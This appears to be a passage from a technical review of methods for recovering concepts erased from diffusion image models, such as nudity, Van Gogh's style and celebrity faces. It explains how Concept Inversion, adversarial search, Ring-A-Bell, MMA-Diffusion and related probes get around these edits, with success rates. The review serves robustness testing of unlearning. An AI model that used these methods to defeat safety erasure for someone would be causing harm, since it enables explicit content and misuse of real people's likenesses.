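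A tester can't use these results to work out which erasure methods share weaknesses, because the pattern changes with the concept. Concept Ablation's embedding for Obama scored 10% on UCE, but its embedding for Emma Watson scored 86.5%, above the 57.5% for UCE's own embedding. ESD's embeddings scored 6% on Forget-Me-Not for Obama and 55.5% for Watson.

All of these models started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Changing the base model adds another obstacle. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used UnlearnDiffAtk to optimise prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then tested them on SDXL-Turbo, a faster model with a different architecture. Even with nothing erased, SDXL-Turbo produced the target only 31.1% of the time, averaged over explicit content, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, compared with about 94% for ordinary prompts for the same four concepts.

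The transferred prompts succeeded 31.1% of the time without an edit and 17.9% of the time after a UCE edit. The 17.9% rate alone would overstate UCE's protection, because the prompts usually failed even without an edit. After an ESD edit they succeeded 31.3% of the time, so ESD gave no protection against these prompts.

### Clusters around the concept's name

Han and colleagues made a scatter plot of embeddings for Obama from the four erased models and the original model, and most of the groups formed separate clusters. They argue that an embedding from one cluster is likely to fail on a model whose working embeddings lie in another.

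Han and colleagues then suggest why an embedding from the original model should do especially badly. Textual inversion on that model probably settles close to the token embedding of the concept's name, where a working solution is easiest to find. Most erasure methods also use the name to decide what to change, so they disrupt this region most. Han and colleagues describe the concept as spread unevenly over the embedding space, with a dense region around its name and sparse regions further away. Erasure covers the dense region and tends to miss the sparse ones, so an embedding that survives several kinds of erasure would have to come from a sparse region.

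An ablation, in which they removed one part of their method to test its contribution, gives this some support. They searched for a face on the original model using ordinary textual inversion, then using a modified search that repeatedly erases what it finds and looks elsewhere. The ordinary embeddings worked poorly on most of the erased models, while the modified search improved as it went on. The exception was Concept Ablation, where the ordinary embeddings did recover the face. Its cluster was also the only one in the scatter plot that overlapped substantially with the original model's, so both results suggest that transfer should be easiest there.

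This evidence is suggestive but leaves much of the explanation untested. The plot covers only one person. Han and colleagues do not measure density, and they call the idea "one possible explanation". The modified search might also succeed simply because it produces more varied candidates, wherever they lie.

Separate clusters alone cannot explain why transfer works in only one direction, because the distance between ESD's cluster and UCE's is the same both ways. Let S_ESD be the set of embeddings that make the ESD model draw Obama, and S_UCE the corresponding set for UCE. A search on ESD returns a member of S_ESD, which transfers if it also belongs to S_UCE. If S_ESD is small and lies mostly inside S_UCE, most embeddings that work on ESD will also work on UCE, but an embedding picked from S_UCE will usually fail on ESD. The Obama figures fit this arrangement, including the fact that ESD was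 hard to defeat even when the search used its own weights.

These sets may differ because the two methods edit the model differently. UCE replaces a cross-attention matrix W with W + ΔW. The edit has little effect on a text vector x if ΔW x is small, so a search on the UCE model can succeed by finding a vector that meets this condition and still evokes Obama. The ESD variant that Han and colleagues used for faces also changes the cross-attention layers, but through 1,000 training updates. This produces a different ΔW, which may strongly affect a vector that UCE's ΔW barely affects. Nobody has checked this explanation against the transfer results.

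Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give a reason to doubt that each model has its own cluster. They ran many searches for inputs that produce Van Gogh's style, starting some near the encoded prompt that names the painter and others from random characters. The searches found working inputs near almost every starting point. These inputs clustered by starting point, and they saw no clear difference between the original model and the erased ones.

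If that also holds for Han and colleagues' embeddings, a cluster may reflect where a search began more than where a model is vulnerable. Working inputs could be scattered throughout the space, with each search stopping at the one nearest its starting point that works on its own model. The embeddings would still often fail on other models, because each search optimizes only for success on its own.

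The two studies searched different spaces, so their results do not directly conflict. Han and colleagues learned the embedding of a single token, whereas Beerens and colleagues adjusted the whole encoded prompt, which gives a search far more freedom. Beerens and colleagues also found that searches starting near the painter's name moved away from it more on erased models than on the original model. This supports the density explanation, since one would expect it if erasure had mainly disrupted the region around the name. Repeating Han and colleagues' plot with several starting points for each model would help distinguish between the two explanations.

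### Why embeddings transfer back to the original model

Pham and colleagues reported that learned embeddings transfer from an erased model to the original. They took embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased, gave them to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and got pictures in that style. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who were concerned with transfer between erased models and from the original to an erased one.

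An embedding that evokes Van Gogh despite an edit should usually also evoke him in the original model, which has lost nothing. But an embedding found on the original model may not work on an edited one, because the search that found it never had to get around an edit. In Han and colleagues' ablation, such embeddings performed poorly on most of the erased models.

*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) supports Pham and colleagues' finding with a different probe, SubAttack. Embeddings that SubAttack learned on several erased models also had high success rates on the original model. The paper concludes that the erased models inherited these embeddings from the original.

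The embedding probably already evoked Van Gogh before the edit, and the edit missed it. Pham and colleagues instead took the transfer as evidence that erasure remaps a concept to a new place in token space. But if the edit had given Van Gogh a new location, we would not expect the original model to respond to it.

Transfer back to the original model is of little use to a black-box tester, because the original already generates the concept when prompted with its name. The tester needs an embedding that works on an unknown erased model, and Pham and colleagues did not test whether their embeddings transferred from one erased model to another.

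### Why a few words can recover a dog but not a face

For some concepts, UnlearnDiffAtk finds no prompt that works even on the model it searches, so poor transfer is often not the reason it fails. Han and colleagues ran it on each of their four erased models. When the target was a dog, the success rates on the searched models, with the rates for the word "dog" in parentheses, were 29% for UCE (0%), 57% for ESD (16%), 70% for Forget-Me-Not (65%) and 52% for Concept Ablation (12%). These prompts also transferred to other models. The one found on ESD succeeded 37% of the time on UCE and 62% on Concept Ablation, more often than the prompts found on those models.

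UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate never exceeded 1% for Obama or 3% for Emma Watson on any model, regardless of which model it had searched. Emma Watson's name alone reached 3% on the Forget-Me-Not model. Ring-A-Bell, which also produces ordinary tokens, reached at most 1% for either person. Concept Inversion recovered both faces from the same models, so the models could still generate them.

Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the discrete nature of text. An embedding can change by any small amount, and a slight change may alter the shape of a nose or a jaw, but a token search can only switch between real tokens. Each time it replaces an improved embedding with a real token, it may lose the small adjustment that produced the likeness.

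This matters less for a dog because many inputs can produce one. The vocabulary includes breeds, related animals and words that often appear beside dogs in captions, and an edit aimed at "dog" may leave many of these usable. The test is also easy to pass because the detector accepts any dog. Similarly, *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* translated embeddings for an erased "church" back into words and found an old regional term for a church among them.

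A person's face has few alternatives of this kind. Words can describe a man's age, build and clothes, but thousands of men fit the description, and the detector accepts only one. The main text that identifies the individual is his name, which the edit targets.

How easily a concept can be erased or restored may depend more on whether other words lead to similar pictures than on how narrow the concept is. Han and colleagues conclude that narrower concepts are easier to erase and harder to restore. But they class the jeep as a narrow object, and Ring-A-Bell recovered it between 28% and 62% of the time, whereas it did worse on the springer than the breed's plain name did. A likely reason is that other words for off-road vehicles lead to pictures close enough for the classifier to label them as jeeps, while few words apart from the breed's name lead to a springer.

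Results for painting styles show how much an attack's success also depends on its search for inputs. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD 32% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 0% of the time in Han and colleagues'. The two groups' erased models clearly differed, since Zhang and colleagues' UCE model still produced the style for 62% of prompts without any attack, while Han and colleagues' UCE model never did.

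Beerens and colleagues then showed that a better search can succeed with text alone. Their method, RECORD, starts with 64 random tokens and improves them one position at a time, making 20 passes through the prompt. At each position, it uses gradients to choose 64 promising tokens, tests each one, and keeps the best only if it reduces the loss. The loss compares the erased model's predictions with those of the original model given the painter's name, so RECORD needs the weights of both models.

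On ESD, RECORD recovered Van Gogh's style 64.0% of the time using 64 tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk, also using 64 tokens, recovered it 5.4% of the time, and prompting with the painter's name recovered it 3.4% of the time. When Beerens and colleagues optimised the whole encoded prompt instead of tokens, success rose to 99.8%. Restricting the input to real tokens therefore makes the style harder to recover, but UnlearnDiffAtk's very low scores came largely from its weak search.

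In Han and colleagues' tests on people, UnlearnDiffAtk was limited to three tokens and Ring-A-Bell to 16. A longer prompt and a stronger search might also find a likeness that these two probes missed, but Beerens and colleagues did not test faces.

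## Searching on the original model for an input that survives erasure

Textual inversion on the original model tends to return an embedding close to the concept's name, where erasure probably has the most effect. To avoid this, Han and colleagues make the original model forget each embedding the search finds, so that the search finds a different one. They call this adversarial search. It requires a private copy of the original model and pictures of the target concept, but does not use the erased model. The result is an embedding, so a tester can use it only if the erased model accepts embeddings as input.

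### Finding an embedding, then erasing it

Suppose the target is the English springer. The tester collects photographs of springers and writes the prompt "a photo of S", where S is a placeholder with an adjustable embedding v. The search then goes round a loop:

1. With the copy's weights frozen, the tester adds noise to a photograph and adjusts v so that the copy predicts the noise better. This is ordinary textual inversion, and it leads to an embedding that makes the copy draw springers.
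2. The tester adds the current v to a list of candidates.
3. Every so often, the tester freezes v and fine-tunes the copy until "a photo of S" gives the same noise prediction as the neutral prompt "a photo of". The embedding now produces a nondescript picture instead of a springer.
4. The tester returns to the first step and carries on adjusting v, this time on the altered copy.

After each erasure, the search continues from the embedding that has just stopped working, and the copy keeps all its earlier edits. The candidates therefore form a path that starts where plain textual inversion would end and continues through embeddings that the earlier edits missed. In the scatter plot of embeddings for Obama, these candidates formed a long band that extended towards several of the single-model clusters.

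The fine-tuning step resembles Concept Ablation, which trains the model to make the same prediction for the target's name as for a broader anchor concept. Han and colleagues describe their version as more general because it doesn't require choosing an anchor. In effect, it uses "a photo of" as the anchor for every concept and applies the edit to the learned embedding instead of the name.

### The objective and its relaxation

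Han and colleagues write the search as a contest over the error in predicting the noise ε:

min_v max_θ average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c(v), t)‖²

The search adjusts the embedding v to lower the error on photographs of springers, and adjusts the weights θ to raise it. If all the weights could change without limit, this problem would have no useful solution, because the predictions could be made arbitrarily bad for any embedding and no embedding would do better than another. The procedure works because each erasing step is limited and each new embedding has to work despite all the edits so far.

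Raising the error directly also damages the model's ability to draw anything else, a problem that Kumari and colleagues had already met. Han and colleagues get round it with the triangle inequality. Let ε̃ be some other noise vector whose distance from the true noise ε is at least d, and write ε_θ for the prediction that the model makes with v in the prompt. Then

‖ε − ε_θ‖ ≥ ‖ε − ε̃‖ − ‖ε_θ − ε̃‖ ≥ d − ‖ε_θ − ε̃‖

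The first inequality holds because the straight line from ε to ε̃ cannot be longer than a path through ε_θ. The second uses the assumption about d. The expression on the right is a lower bound on the error, and moving ε_θ closer to ε̃ raises it. The erasing step can therefore minimise ‖ε_θ − ε̃‖², which is much safer to train on than an error with no upper limit.

This example uses two numbers in place of the thousands in a real latent. Let the true noise be ε = (1, 2) and let ε̃ = (4, 6), so the distance between them is d = 5. Before the erasing step, the embedding works well and the model predicts (1, 3), with an error of 1. The prediction is 4.24 from ε̃, so the lower bound is 5 − 4.24 = 0.76. Fine-tuning then moves the prediction to (4, 5), which is only 1 from ε̃. The bound rises to 4 and the actual error rises to 4.24. If fine-tuning moved the prediction all the way to ε̃, the error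 would be 5. The bound could rise no further, so fine-tuning would not push the prediction past ε̃, which is how the relaxation limits the damage.

For ε̃, Han and colleagues take the original model's prediction under the neutral prompt. Computing it would mean keeping an untouched second copy of the network in memory, so they substitute the altered copy's current prediction:

‖ε_θ(z_t, c(v), t) − sg[ε_θ(z_t, c_neutral, t)]‖²

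The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the bracketed term as a constant. Each update then pulls "a photo of S" towards "a photo of" and not the reverse. Han and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they write that this protects the model's ability to draw neutral images, because both prompts run through the same weights. An update aimed at one can still shift the other, and the target may drift over many rounds.

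### Whether d can be large

A large d makes the bound strong, so Han and colleagues say that ε̃ should be far from ε. But their ε̃ is itself a prediction of ε, and training has brought it as close to the true noise as the network can get without a description of the photograph. The example above, with d = 5 and an initial error of 1, therefore makes the bound look stronger than it is in practice.

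In a more realistic example, the prediction with the neutral prompt is almost as accurate as the prediction with the embedding. If ε is still (1, 2), but the neutral prediction is (1.3, 2.4) and the prediction with the embedding is (1.1, 2.2), then d is 0.5 and the initial error is 0.22. Complete erasure raises the error to 0.5, and the bound guarantees no larger increase.

Erasure can raise the error by at most g, the distance between the two predictions. If the initial error is e, then by the triangle inequality again, the neutral prediction's error is at most e + g. In the example, g is 0.28 and the error rises by 0.28, both to two decimal places. Choosing photographs on which the network predicts badly would make d larger, but would not help unless the embedding also changed the prediction a lot.

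Han and colleagues do not measure d, and the search never uses it. d is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient and the training step is the same whether d is large or small. The step is easier to justify without the bound, because it removes the difference that the embedding makes to the model's prediction. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar difference, between the predictions for a concept and for an empty prompt, as the signal that carries the concept. A difference that is small compared with the noise can still determine what the model draws, since guidance multiplies it at every step. The relaxation therefore gives only a weak guarantee about the original min-max problem, but the training step is a sensible way to erase an embedding.

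### Results on four erasure methods

Han and colleagues erased each concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation, using the official code for each method. To detect the concepts in images, they used the object detector YOLOv3 for dogs and cars, a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet photos for springers and jeeps, a classifier from the UnlearnDiffAtk study for painting styles, NudeNet for explicit images, and Giphy's celebrity detector for faces.

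The main comparison included Concept Inversion embeddings learned on only two of the four erased models, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation. The appendix adds embeddings learned on the other two, and some of these are stronger. For each concept, the next table uses whichever of the four embeddings had the highest average. It gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the target, both averaged over the four erased models and for the most resistant one.

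| Target concept | Concept's name, average | Best Concept Inversion embedding, average | Best Concept Inversion embedding, lowest | Adversarial search, average | Adversarial search, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 23.3 | 87.8 | 82 | 94.5 | 84 |
| Car | 47.3 | 96.5 | 89 | 97.0 | 91 |
| Jeep | 11.8 | 92.0 | 81 | 98.5 | 97 |
| English springer | 17.8 | 33.5 | 16 | 42.8 | 13 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 39.0 | 9 | 45.3 | 34 |
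| Marc Chagall's style | 0.5 | 60.6 | 34 | 68.3 | 49 |
| Explicit content | 17.2 | 53.5 | 20.9 | 64.9 | 41.8 |
| Barack Obama | 0.0 | 37.5 | 6 | 55.5 | 32 |
| Emma Watson | 0.8 | 62.6 | 25.5 | 66.4 | 56.5 |

The search had the highest average for every concept. Its most impressive result is probably Obama, whom neither text-only probe in the main comparison recovered even once. For Obama, the search scored 55.5%, against 27.0% for the best Concept Inversion embedding in the main comparison and 37.5% for the embedding learned on ESD. But its lead was under four points for Emma Watson and half a point for cars.

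These averages also favour Concept Inversion because each includes the model on which the embedding was learned, where the tester had full access. The best embedding for Emma Watson was learned on the Concept Ablation model and scored 93% there, but it averaged 52.5% on the other three models, where the search averaged 65.3%. Picking the best of four embeddings after seeing the results gives Concept Inversion another advantage that a tester in the field would not have.

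For a tester who doesn't know which erasure method the developer used, a probe's lowest score across methods may matter more than its average. The search does well by that measure on styles and faces. The strongest Concept Inversion embedding for Obama almost never worked on Forget-Me-Not, while the search never fell below 32%. On the UCE model, however, the Concept Inversion embedding from ESD did better than the search, recovering Obama in 67% of images compared with 39%.

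### Erasures that had already failed

Some of the images in these averages cannot count as recoveries, because the erased model already generated the concept when prompted with its name. Forget-Me-Not still produced the springer 69% of the time, and the search raised this to 90%. That model accounts for more than half of the search's total score for the breed.

Without Forget-Me-Not, the springer's name averaged 0.7% and the search averaged 27.0%. The Concept Inversion embedding learned on ESD averaged 28.0% on the same three models, which include ESD. So the search did recover an erased springer, but less often than the headline figure of 42.8% and with no clear lead over the stronger baseline. For dogs, leaving out Forget-Me-Not strengthens the result. The name then averages 9.3% and the search 98.0%, a clear recovery.

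Cars are the least informative test of the search. The word "car" alone still worked 80% of the time on Concept Ablation and 72% on Forget-Me-Not, so high scores there are weak evidence that the search helps. Painting styles and faces are better tests, since prompting by name hardly ever worked on any of the four models.

The results also depend on which edits were tested. Han and colleagues used ESD-x for objects, styles and faces, although Gandikota and colleagues had used ESD-u to erase whole objects. ESD-x and UCE change only the cross-attention layers, so it is unsurprising that the ability to draw the concept survived elsewhere in the network. The explicit-content test used ESD-u instead, and the search still raised the rate from 10.4% to 72.4%. The search gives good evidence that most of these edits left the ability in place, but an edit designed for what Lu and colleagues call destruction-based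 removal would need its own test.

### More artists and more faces

Han and colleagues also tried the search on more artists and celebrities, this time running the resulting embeddings on the original model as well. The names themselves averaged 1% or less on the erased models for all eight targets below.

| Target concept | Name on original model | Search embedding on original model | Search embedding on erased models, average | Search embedding on erased models, range |
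|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet's style | 100.0 | 50.0 | 15.8 | 9.0–29.0 |
| Picasso's style | 30.0 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 9.5–40.5 |
| Chagall's style | 99.5 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 49.0–86.0 |
| Emma Watson | 99.0 | 89.5 | 66.4 | 56.5–70.5 |
| Brad Pitt | 100.0 | 98.0 | 91.3 | 81.5–97.0 |
| Angelina Jolie | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.0 | 70.5–99.0 |
| Tom Cruise | 100.0 | 84.5 | 46.9 | 23.0–70.5 |
| Hillary Clinton | 100.0 | 82.5 | 61.0 | 37.0–85.0 |

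The scores on the erased models should be read against the two columns for the original model. For Monet, the embedding worked only half the time even with nothing erased, so the weakness of the search, rather than successful erasure, explains much of the low score on the erased models. For Picasso, the detector recognised the style in only 30% of the pictures that the original model generated from the painter's name. The average of 20.9% is about two thirds of what the embedding achieved before any edit.

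Later candidates come from a copy that many rounds of fine-tuning have altered, and an embedding could exploit a quirk specific to that copy. The same columns show that, apart from the two painters just mentioned, the embeddings scored above 80% on the untouched original, so most of them evoke the concept without relying on such a quirk.

Han and colleagues describe identity as the hardest kind of concept to restore, which was true for text prompts. But a searched embedding restored Brad Pitt almost as often as a dog and far more often than Monet's style. Scores from different detectors are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that a face is hard to restore mainly because so few words produce it.

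### Choosing one embedding from the set

The algorithm returns the whole list of candidates. Han and colleagues write that the transferable embedding is among them, but give no rule for identifying it. Their appendix lists the learning rates but not how many rounds the search ran or how often it erased, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose those settings and a selection rule.

The omission leaves unclear whether this probe is adaptive. In the ablation, Han and colleagues fed embeddings to the erased models every 200 epochs (one epoch is a round of adjusting v on one photograph) and recorded how strongly the detector responded. If they chose the embeddings for their main results the same way, the search itself didn't use the erased model, but the choice of embeddings depended on that model's images. The probe would then be adaptive and use up queries. For instance, trying 20 candidates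 with ten images each takes 200 images before the real test begins.

Choosing the candidate that succeeds most often can also inflate the score. If all 20 candidates have a long-run success rate of 30% and each is tested on ten images, the chance that at least one succeeds six times or more is about 62%. Reporting that candidate's results on those ten images would give a rate at least twice the true one. Generating new images for the chosen candidate removes this error but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

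A tester could choose a candidate without querying the erased model. The simplest rule is to take the last candidate, or the last that still works on the original model. A better rule might be to erase the concept from several private copies of the original model with published methods, then keep the candidate that works on most of them. To show that this choice transfers to other erasure methods, the tester would have to report results on a method not used in the selection. Until someone runs such a test, Han and colleagues' scores are stronger evidence that a working embedding exists on the search path than that a tester could find it without querying the erased model.

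### What the erasing step contributes

Han and colleagues' ablation is the main evidence that the erasing step helps. Without that step, embeddings for a face worked poorly on most of the erased models.

In one variant of their black-box probe, Weng and colleagues leave the original model unaltered and add slight noise to the reference pictures instead. Like erasing, this might keep the search from settling on the nearest solution. A direct comparison would test both methods on the same erased models, with the same pictures and the same number of candidates.

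### What later work has used instead

Recent robustness tests have mostly used other probes. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* uses UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and Concept Inversion. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), which proposes a training-free erasure method, tests it with Concept Inversion, UnlearnDiffAtk and two other attacks. Concept Inversion, which searches embeddings, and UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches tokens, both need the erased model's weights. The scores for adversarial search therefore still come largely from the study that introduced it.

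The closest relative is SubAttack, from *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*. It also finds an embedding, removes it and searches again, but it works on the erased model and removes the embedding from the vocabulary instead of the network. If v is the embedding just found, every word embedding w becomes

w − (w·v / ‖v‖²) v

This subtracts the part of w that points along v. If v is (1, 0), the word embedding (2, 3) becomes (0, 3). SubAttack builds each new embedding as a weighted sum of the resulting word embeddings, so it is at right angles to the earlier ones. An attack consists of five such embeddings.

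Embeddings that SubAttack learned on an ESD model transferred well to models erased with Forget-Me-Not, UCE and SPM, a method that adds small adapters to the network. For churches, they succeeded 89.6% of the time on average, compared with 84.6% for Concept Inversion embeddings from the same ESD model and 34.0% for the original prompts. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 82.8%, 65.7% and 45.6%. SubAttack counts as successful if any of its five embeddings works, so part of its lead may come from having more attempts.

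These results support the idea that searching repeatedly, and removing each embedding found before searching again, produces embeddings that transfer between models. They also show how much transfer depends on how well the target model had erased the concept to begin with. Concept Inversion embeddings for Van Gogh transferred from ESD to Forget-Me-Not with 72.3% success in this study but 9% in Han and colleagues'. The Forget-Me-Not model here was easier to defeat because it still produced the style for 21.6% of ordinary prompts, whereas Han and colleagues' never did. The study compares its attack with UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion but not with adversarial search, so the two search procedures have not yet been tested on the same models.

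### Newer architectures

Han and colleagues' results all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer models such as FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, predict a velocity instead of noise, and use a different text encoder, T5. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that attacks built for Stable Diffusion did poorly on erased versions of FLUX. They attribute this partly to T5, whose embeddings depend heavily on the whole sentence, and partly to the computation required. FLUX's encoded prompt is nearly 18 times as large as Stable Diffusion's, and optimising a single text prompt can take more than 20 minutes.

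Neither obstacle clearly rules out adversarial search. A token search takes more compute because it has to weigh tens of thousands of vocabulary entries at each step, while an embedding search adjusts one vector. T5 makes it harder to find words near a concept, but textual inversion follows the gradient through the encoder and does not need nearby words. Jiang and colleagues also report that erasure on FLUX works by suppressing attention to the concept's tokens. A learned embedding in place of those tokens might avoid this suppression, but this is an untested guess.

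The mathematics would carry over with little change, because the triangle inequality holds for velocities as well as for noise. Tae and colleagues compute the difference between concept and empty-prompt predictions on both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They use this difference in the opposite direction to Han and colleagues, fine-tuning an erased model until the concept's name changes its predictions again. This raised the average rate of explicit images across six erasure methods from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion.

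We cannot tell from those figures whether a frozen, erased FLUX model would respond to an embedding found on another model. Tae and colleagues need the erased model's weights and train it on the original's predictions, which could reteach the model a concept it had lost. Jiang and colleagues' own attack, ReFlux, also fine-tunes the erased model. Repeating Han and colleagues' test on FLUX would mean running the search on the original model and not changing the erased versions' weights.

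## Prompts prepared in advance with a text encoder

Adversarial search needs a copy of the original model and produces an embedding that can't be typed as a prompt. A tester can avoid both problems by using only the text encoder to search for text whose vectors are associated with the target concept. This produces a list of ordinary prompts that the tester can submit to any number of erased models. Hsu and colleagues' probe, Ring-A-Bell, works this way.

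### The concept vector

Ring-A-Bell begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept. For Van Gogh's style, Hsu and colleagues had ChatGPT write phrases about landscapes, then made a second copy of each phrase that mentioned the painter. If f is the text encoder and N the number of pairs, the concept vector is the average difference between the two halves of a pair:

ĉ = (1/N) Σ [f(prompt with the concept) − f(prompt without it)]

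Averaging cancels much of what is particular to any one pair, such as its scenery. The tester then takes a starting prompt P and adds the concept vector to its embedding, multiplied by a strength η:

target point = f(P) + η ĉ

No text is likely to land exactly on this point. The last step therefore looks for a sequence of K real tokens, P̂, whose embedding comes close:

minimise ‖f(P̂) − target point‖²

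Hsu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm because there are too many sequences to try them all. It starts with 200 random prompts, favours those nearest the target point, and recombines and mutates them over 3,000 generations.

Suppose an encoder represents each prompt as two numbers, and the target concept is a jeep. One pair of prompts describes a beach, encoded as (4, 1) with a jeep and (1, 0) without, a difference of (3, 1). Another pair describes a forest, encoded as (3, 5) with a jeep and (1, 6) without, a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is (2.5, 0), so the second number, which mostly reflects the scenery, cancels out. If the starting prompt is at (1, 3) and η is 2, the target point is (1, 3) + 2 × (2.5, 0) = (6, 3). A string of tokens at (5, 4) has a squared distance of 2 from that point, and one at (2, 3) has a squared distance of 16, so the search ranks the first higher.

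The winning string does not have to contain the word "jeep". It may still produce a jeep if the edit redirected only the name and a few closely related terms, but it will probably fail if the edit affects the whole region of the embedding space around them. The search cannot distinguish these cases because it uses no information about the edit.

### Results from 2023

Hsu and colleagues' main test used 95 nudity prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They built the concept vector from 50 pairs, set K to 16 and η to 3, and generated one image per prompt. On ESD, 12 of the 95 unmodified prompts succeeded (12.6%), compared with 34 of the Ring-A-Bell versions (35.8%).

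Part of that rise occurred because the Ring-A-Bell prompts express the concept more strongly, rather than because they get around the edit. They also raised the original model's rate, from 52.6% to 93.7%. As a share of the original model's rate for the same prompts, ESD's rate rose from 24% to 38%.

Hsu and colleagues also report a success rate of 55.8% on ESD for a "union" of three settings. They made three versions of each starting prompt, one with 16 tokens and two with 77, and counted a success if any of the three worked. This figure is not comparable with the 12.6% for unmodified prompts, which had only one try each. If three tries at an unmodified prompt succeeded independently at that rate, about 33% of the prompts would work at least once without any search. Tries at the same prompt are not independent, so a proper baseline would require generating the extra images.

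Prompt length also affects the success rate. On ESD, prompts succeeded 14.7% of the time at 8 tokens, 35.8% at 16 tokens, and 20.0% at 77 tokens. For violent images, the longest prompts did best. Choosing the length by comparing such success rates would make the probe adaptive.

Replacing the genetic algorithm with PeZ, a gradient-based search for tokens, left the success rate on the original model at 93.7% but lowered the rate on ESD from 35.8% to 11.6%. Two sets of prompts can therefore succeed equally often on the original model but at very different rates on an edited one.

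The results on Midjourney and other online services are weaker evidence about prompts prepared in advance, because Hsu and colleagues manually modified many of the Ring-A-Bell prompts to suit each service.

### QF-Attack and MMA-Diffusion

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduced an earlier method, QF-Attack, which also compares paired prompts but for almost the opposite purpose, to make an unedited model leave something out of a picture. It uses only the text encoder to choose five characters to add to the prompt. Zhuang and colleagues contrast this with a previous attack that needed 10,000 queries to find one prompt.

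For each dimension of the embedding, QF-Attack records whether the difference between paired prompts is positive or negative. It keeps the dimensions where the sign is the same for nearly all pairs. Zhuang and colleagues used ten pairs and a threshold that requires all ten signs to match. In the jeep example, QF-Attack would keep the first dimension, where the differences are 3 and 2, and discard the second, where they are 1 and −1. It then searches for characters that change the prompt's embedding as much as possible in the dimensions it kept.

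Ring-A-Bell also keeps the size and direction of the average difference, so it can add a concept as well as disturb one. When Hsu and colleagues adapted QF-Attack as a baseline, it succeeded on only 6.3% of prompts against ESD, half the success rate of the unmodified prompts.

MMA-Diffusion does without a concept vector. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, start with a complete description of the image they want and search for different text with nearly the same embedding:

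maximise cos(f(P_target), f(P̂))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. In the two-number example, (2, 1) and (6, 3) match perfectly under MMA-Diffusion's measure but are far apart under Ring-A-Bell's, which is distance. MMA-Diffusion starts with random tokens, uses gradients through the encoder to choose replacements, and excludes a list of forbidden words. It is designed to reproduce one particular scene, whereas Ring-A-Bell strengthens a concept in whatever scene the starting prompt describes.

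Papers disagree on whether MMA-Diffusion is a black-box probe. Yang and colleagues call their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 white-box because the attacker has the full model. They call their tests on SDXL and Safe Latent Diffusion black-box because they reused the prompts from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Komaei Koma and colleagues classify both MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell as black-box methods with access to the target's text encoder. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since MMA-Diffusion's text search never computes gradients through the U-Net and therefore needs the same access as Ring-A-Bell when the erased model's encoder is unchanged.

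### Faces, styles and single breeds

Han and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell on their four erased models with 30 pairs, 16 tokens and a strength of 3. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the target.

| Target concept | Concept's name, average | Ring-A-Bell, average | Ring-A-Bell, highest on any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 23.3 | 54.0 | 66 |
| Car | 47.3 | 48.3 | 67 |
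| Jeep | 11.8 | 41.3 | 62 |
| English springer | 17.8 | 4.3 | 16 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Marc Chagall's style | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Barack Obama | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Emma Watson | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

The dog and the jeep are clear recoveries. For cars, Ring-A-Bell did only slightly better on average than the plain word, and for the springer it did worse. It almost never recovered a style or a face.

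The settings might explain some of the failures on styles. For Van Gogh, Hsu and colleagues had used a strength of 0.9, less than a third of Han and colleagues' value. They published pictures in which ESD, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not models again produced images in his style, but did not report a success rate.

A later test suggests that the edits were mostly responsible. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Ring-A-Bell prompts produced Van Gogh's style 90% of the time on the original model, but 6% of the time after editing with ESD and 14% after editing with Concept Ablation. Ordinary prompts for the style succeeded 2% and 12% of the time on the same edited models.

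Faces are difficult for MMA-Diffusion too. When Yang and colleagues excluded a politician's name from the search, the images often showed someone associated with him, such as Obama instead of Joe Biden. This fits the earlier explanation that few words other than a name lead to one particular face.

Ring-A-Bell also tended to do worst against UCE. It recovered dogs 29% of the time from the UCE model, compared with 59% to 66% from the other three, and cars 21% of the time, compared with 51% to 67%. This may be because UCE's edit affects similar text vectors in almost the same way, so it changes a prompt whose vectors closely resemble those of the concept's name about as much as it changes the name itself.

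### When the encoder is different

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts can work on a model whose text encoder differs from the one used to prepare them, but the evidence comes mainly from models with nothing erased. Yang and colleagues counted an MMA-Diffusion prompt as successful if any of four images showed explicit content. By that count, the prompts succeeded 83.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 73.7% on SDXL, which uses different text encoders. Extra tries again made a large difference, since the rate on SDXL was 44.8% with only one image per prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompts transfer because encoders trained on similar data learn similar embedding spaces.

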